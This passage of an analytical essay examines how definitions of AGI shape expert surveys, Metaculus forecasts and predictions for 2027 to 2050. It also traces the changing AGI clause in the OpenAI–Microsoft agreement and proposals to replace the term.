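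Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to consider such a disruption very probable.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", though this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

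The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time. Someone who pictures a surgeon may remember that surgeons also calm frightened patients and decide when not to operate, details that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

Respondents may also have imagined companies replacing their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a specialist report, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out. A busy researcher filling in the questionnaire could easily have made it too.

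The way people had to express their answers made a further difference. Half of them named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any curve fitting:

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task | Every occupation |
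|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

On the question about tasks, people who named a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, but people who gave probabilities gave only a 30% chance by then. Their median reached 50% at 40 years.

Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate, which reaches 50% in 2073. He recommends reporting a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the questions makes sense if respondents understood both as the same event and the wording merely pushed their answers in opposite directions. But if many of them thought the occupations question was about adoption, 2073 is a blend of dates for two different events. Adamczewski also found that the tasks date had received far more publicity than the occupations date, so many readers know only the earlier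 one.

The forecasts themselves are now out of date. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in three years. AI Impacts has run a later round. In 2025, replying to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". But in April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

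### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids some of this ambiguity by listing the tests a system has to pass. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Both require a single unified system and use tests that, on paper, look like a fair sample of human abilities. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes the tests for "weakly general" AI, which a typical college-educated person should be able to pass.

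| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, and the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
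| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems, and assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari race car |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.

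On October 26, 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. The range for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. By early December, the estimate for general AI had moved almost seven months earlier, to April 15, 2030.

The two medians haven't moved together. In late October 2025, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. Over the next year, the date for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier. The date for weakly general AI slipped to June 2028 on Metaculus in mid-2026, then ended up only six weeks earlier than it had been in October 2025.

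The weaker milestone is still in the future, even though the models of 2026 are far beyond SAT mathematics, because someone has to build a single system, run all four tests and satisfy the question's rules. The Turing test is a particular obstacle because companies train their chatbots to say that they are AI. A developer could probably adapt a model to hide this, but has little commercial reason to enter it in a suitable contest. The median forecast therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to make the attempt.

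The model car has the opposite effect on the stronger question, where it adds a real ability that many definitions of AGI leave out. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot's hands would fail. This may explain why forecasts on the same Metaculus page seem to put superintelligence before general AI. Forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the October median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, about ten months before the median for *general* AI. The comparison is rough, because different groups answered the questions and medians don't add up exactly. But the forecasts are consistent if a superintelligence could arrive before a robot that is good at building model cars.

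### Milestones behind the dates for 2027 to 2050

Forecasts from late 2026 sound as if they contradict one another until the targets stand beside the dates.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | More than 50% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
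| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | The tests for "general" AI | Median of April 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats most professionals at desk work, as judged by the panel | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind together, can give dates for AGI a year or two apart without disagreeing about the pace of progress, because they define it differently. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, while his "full AGI" can also match the most exceptional human achievements. In November 2026 he provisionally put the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Hassabis has proposed a more demanding test, which very few people in history could have passed. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911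 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that studies how AI could speed up its own development, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as a system that would serve a company better on its own than the world's best human research team would without any AI.

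They all expect this milestone in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Simple extrapolations of several trends now give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

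A Superhuman AI Researcher would not have to be an AGI under most current definitions. It could design better training methods and still be unable to run a school or negotiate with a supplier. Someone who thought automated research would take years to produce those other skills could accept the forecast for 2027 and expect AGI much later.

The rule used to show that the survey answers are inconsistent can also be used to distinguish disagreements about dates from disagreements about what is being forecast. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks can also do what people typically do, so the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 must be at least as high as the probability of AI that beats top experts by then. Legg's 65% for minimal AGI is therefore compatible with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for AI that beats top experts.

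The disagreement with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much harder to explain away. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039.

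Compared with the panel, the AI Futures Project gives a higher probability of reaching a harder target, and by a date 12 years earlier. Some of the difference comes from the questions. The panel was forecasting its own future agreement that AGI exists, which people may dispute long after AGI arrives. The panelists also answered in April and May 2026, before the events of the autumn. Together, these two factors could explain several years of the gap, but probably not all of it, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will advance.

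The panel's experts also expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it by 2028. The experts' date for nearly all desk work was 20 years later than their date for the software tasks. The same group gave both dates in one survey, so the change of target must account for most of the difference.

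### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

An ambiguous definition of AGI can be very expensive in a contract, whereas nobody has to pay when a forecast comes true. Suppose a company owes a partner $5 billion a year until AGI arrives. Going by the October medians on Metaculus, the payments would end about three years and two months earlier if the contract used Metaculus's test for weakly general AI instead of its test for general AI, saving the company roughly $16 billion.

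An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on how AGI was defined. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and received rights to use only the technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. This was meant to keep such an important technology out of one investor's control. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration, and the definition's phrase "most economically valuable work" could be read in several ways.

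In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted a more precise test in 2023: OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do. An extremely popular video generator might earn $100 billion without being able to do anything else, while a system that could do every office job might earn little because rivals offered similar systems at low prices. If the test depended on the *ability* to generate profit, the companies would also have needed a forecast of future earnings, which they could dispute.

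The profit test was more reasonable than it sounds, because the contract's purpose was to repay investors. They would keep their rights until the technology could earn enough to pay them what they had been promised, and AGI was just the name for that point. The confusion arose because the same term meant a financial target in the private contract and a scientific milestone in public.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI in October 2025. According to Willison's history of the clause, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would also continue until the panel's verdict, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft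 could now pursue AGI independently, but it faced limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration.

A panel removes the conflict of interest, since neither company decides alone, but the meaning of AGI remains ambiguous. The models of late 2026 meet some definitions and not others, so the panel could have reached a clear verdict only if the contract specified which definition to use, and the public announcements did not include one. Setting 2030 as the final date for the research rights was a sensible precaution because it limited how much could depend on the verdict.

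In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. They amended the agreement again on April 27, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the clause had ended. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and OpenAI can now offer all its services through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

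The old clause was no longer in force when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, so his words did not raise the question of whether Microsoft was about to lose its rights. Under that clause, the companies might have needed a panel to decide whether he was claiming that AGI had been achieved.

### Proposals to replace the word

Some researchers think this history is a reason to stop using the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, in which people appear to share a goal but want different things and never have to defend their choice. They propose stating specific scientific, engineering and social goals, accepting that there are many worthwhile ones, and involving more people in choosing them.

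The AGI clause supports the complaint about false consensus, since two companies used the same term while its meaning shifted from paid work to profit. The survey results support it less directly. Grace and colleagues avoided the term "AGI" in their questions and spelled out both targets, yet the answers were still 69 years apart, so more specific goals help only if people interpret them the same way.

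In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors propose replacing AGI as a target with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. On this view, how quickly a system adapts to a new task matters most. An advantage of this target is that it doesn't treat human talents as the limit of what is worth building. But using it as a criterion in a contract or a forecast would bring back a familiar argument, because "important" is at least as hard to define as "most economically valuable".

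The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers complaints about vagueness by saying that a vague destination still gives a direction to people who are far away. He is right, but the direction becomes less useful as they get closer. On a flat map, a city 40 kilometers wide takes up about one degree of a traveler's view from 2,000 kilometers away, so travelers heading for different neighborhoods can follow the same road for weeks. From 40 kilometers away, the city takes up about 53 degrees, and they have to decide which neighborhood they are going to.

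When Goertzel and Pennachin chose the term, AI research was far from AGI under any definition. Better learning, wider knowledge and more flexible reasoning would have been progress under all of them, so the exact definition made little difference to what a researcher should do next. By late 2026, what to work on depends on the definition. A developer who wants a full score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition should concentrate on long-term memory, while one who wants to pass Metaculus's stronger test needs better robots. Irving's reply is a good defense of the term's past and of its use as a name for a research field, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a forecast has come true.

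Separately named milestones suit that purpose better. Two people who disagree about "AGI by 2028" may find they agree on when to expect an Automated Coder and disagree only about how soon AI could replace lawyers. But a named milestone can still be imprecise. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on a company's choice between an AI with no human colleagues and the world's best researchers with no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so judges would have to infer the answer from experiments in which each side worked without the other. Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI is a smaller change that keeps the familiar word and separates two targets that might be years apart, but "what people can typically do" still needs a list of tasks before anyone can write it into a contract.
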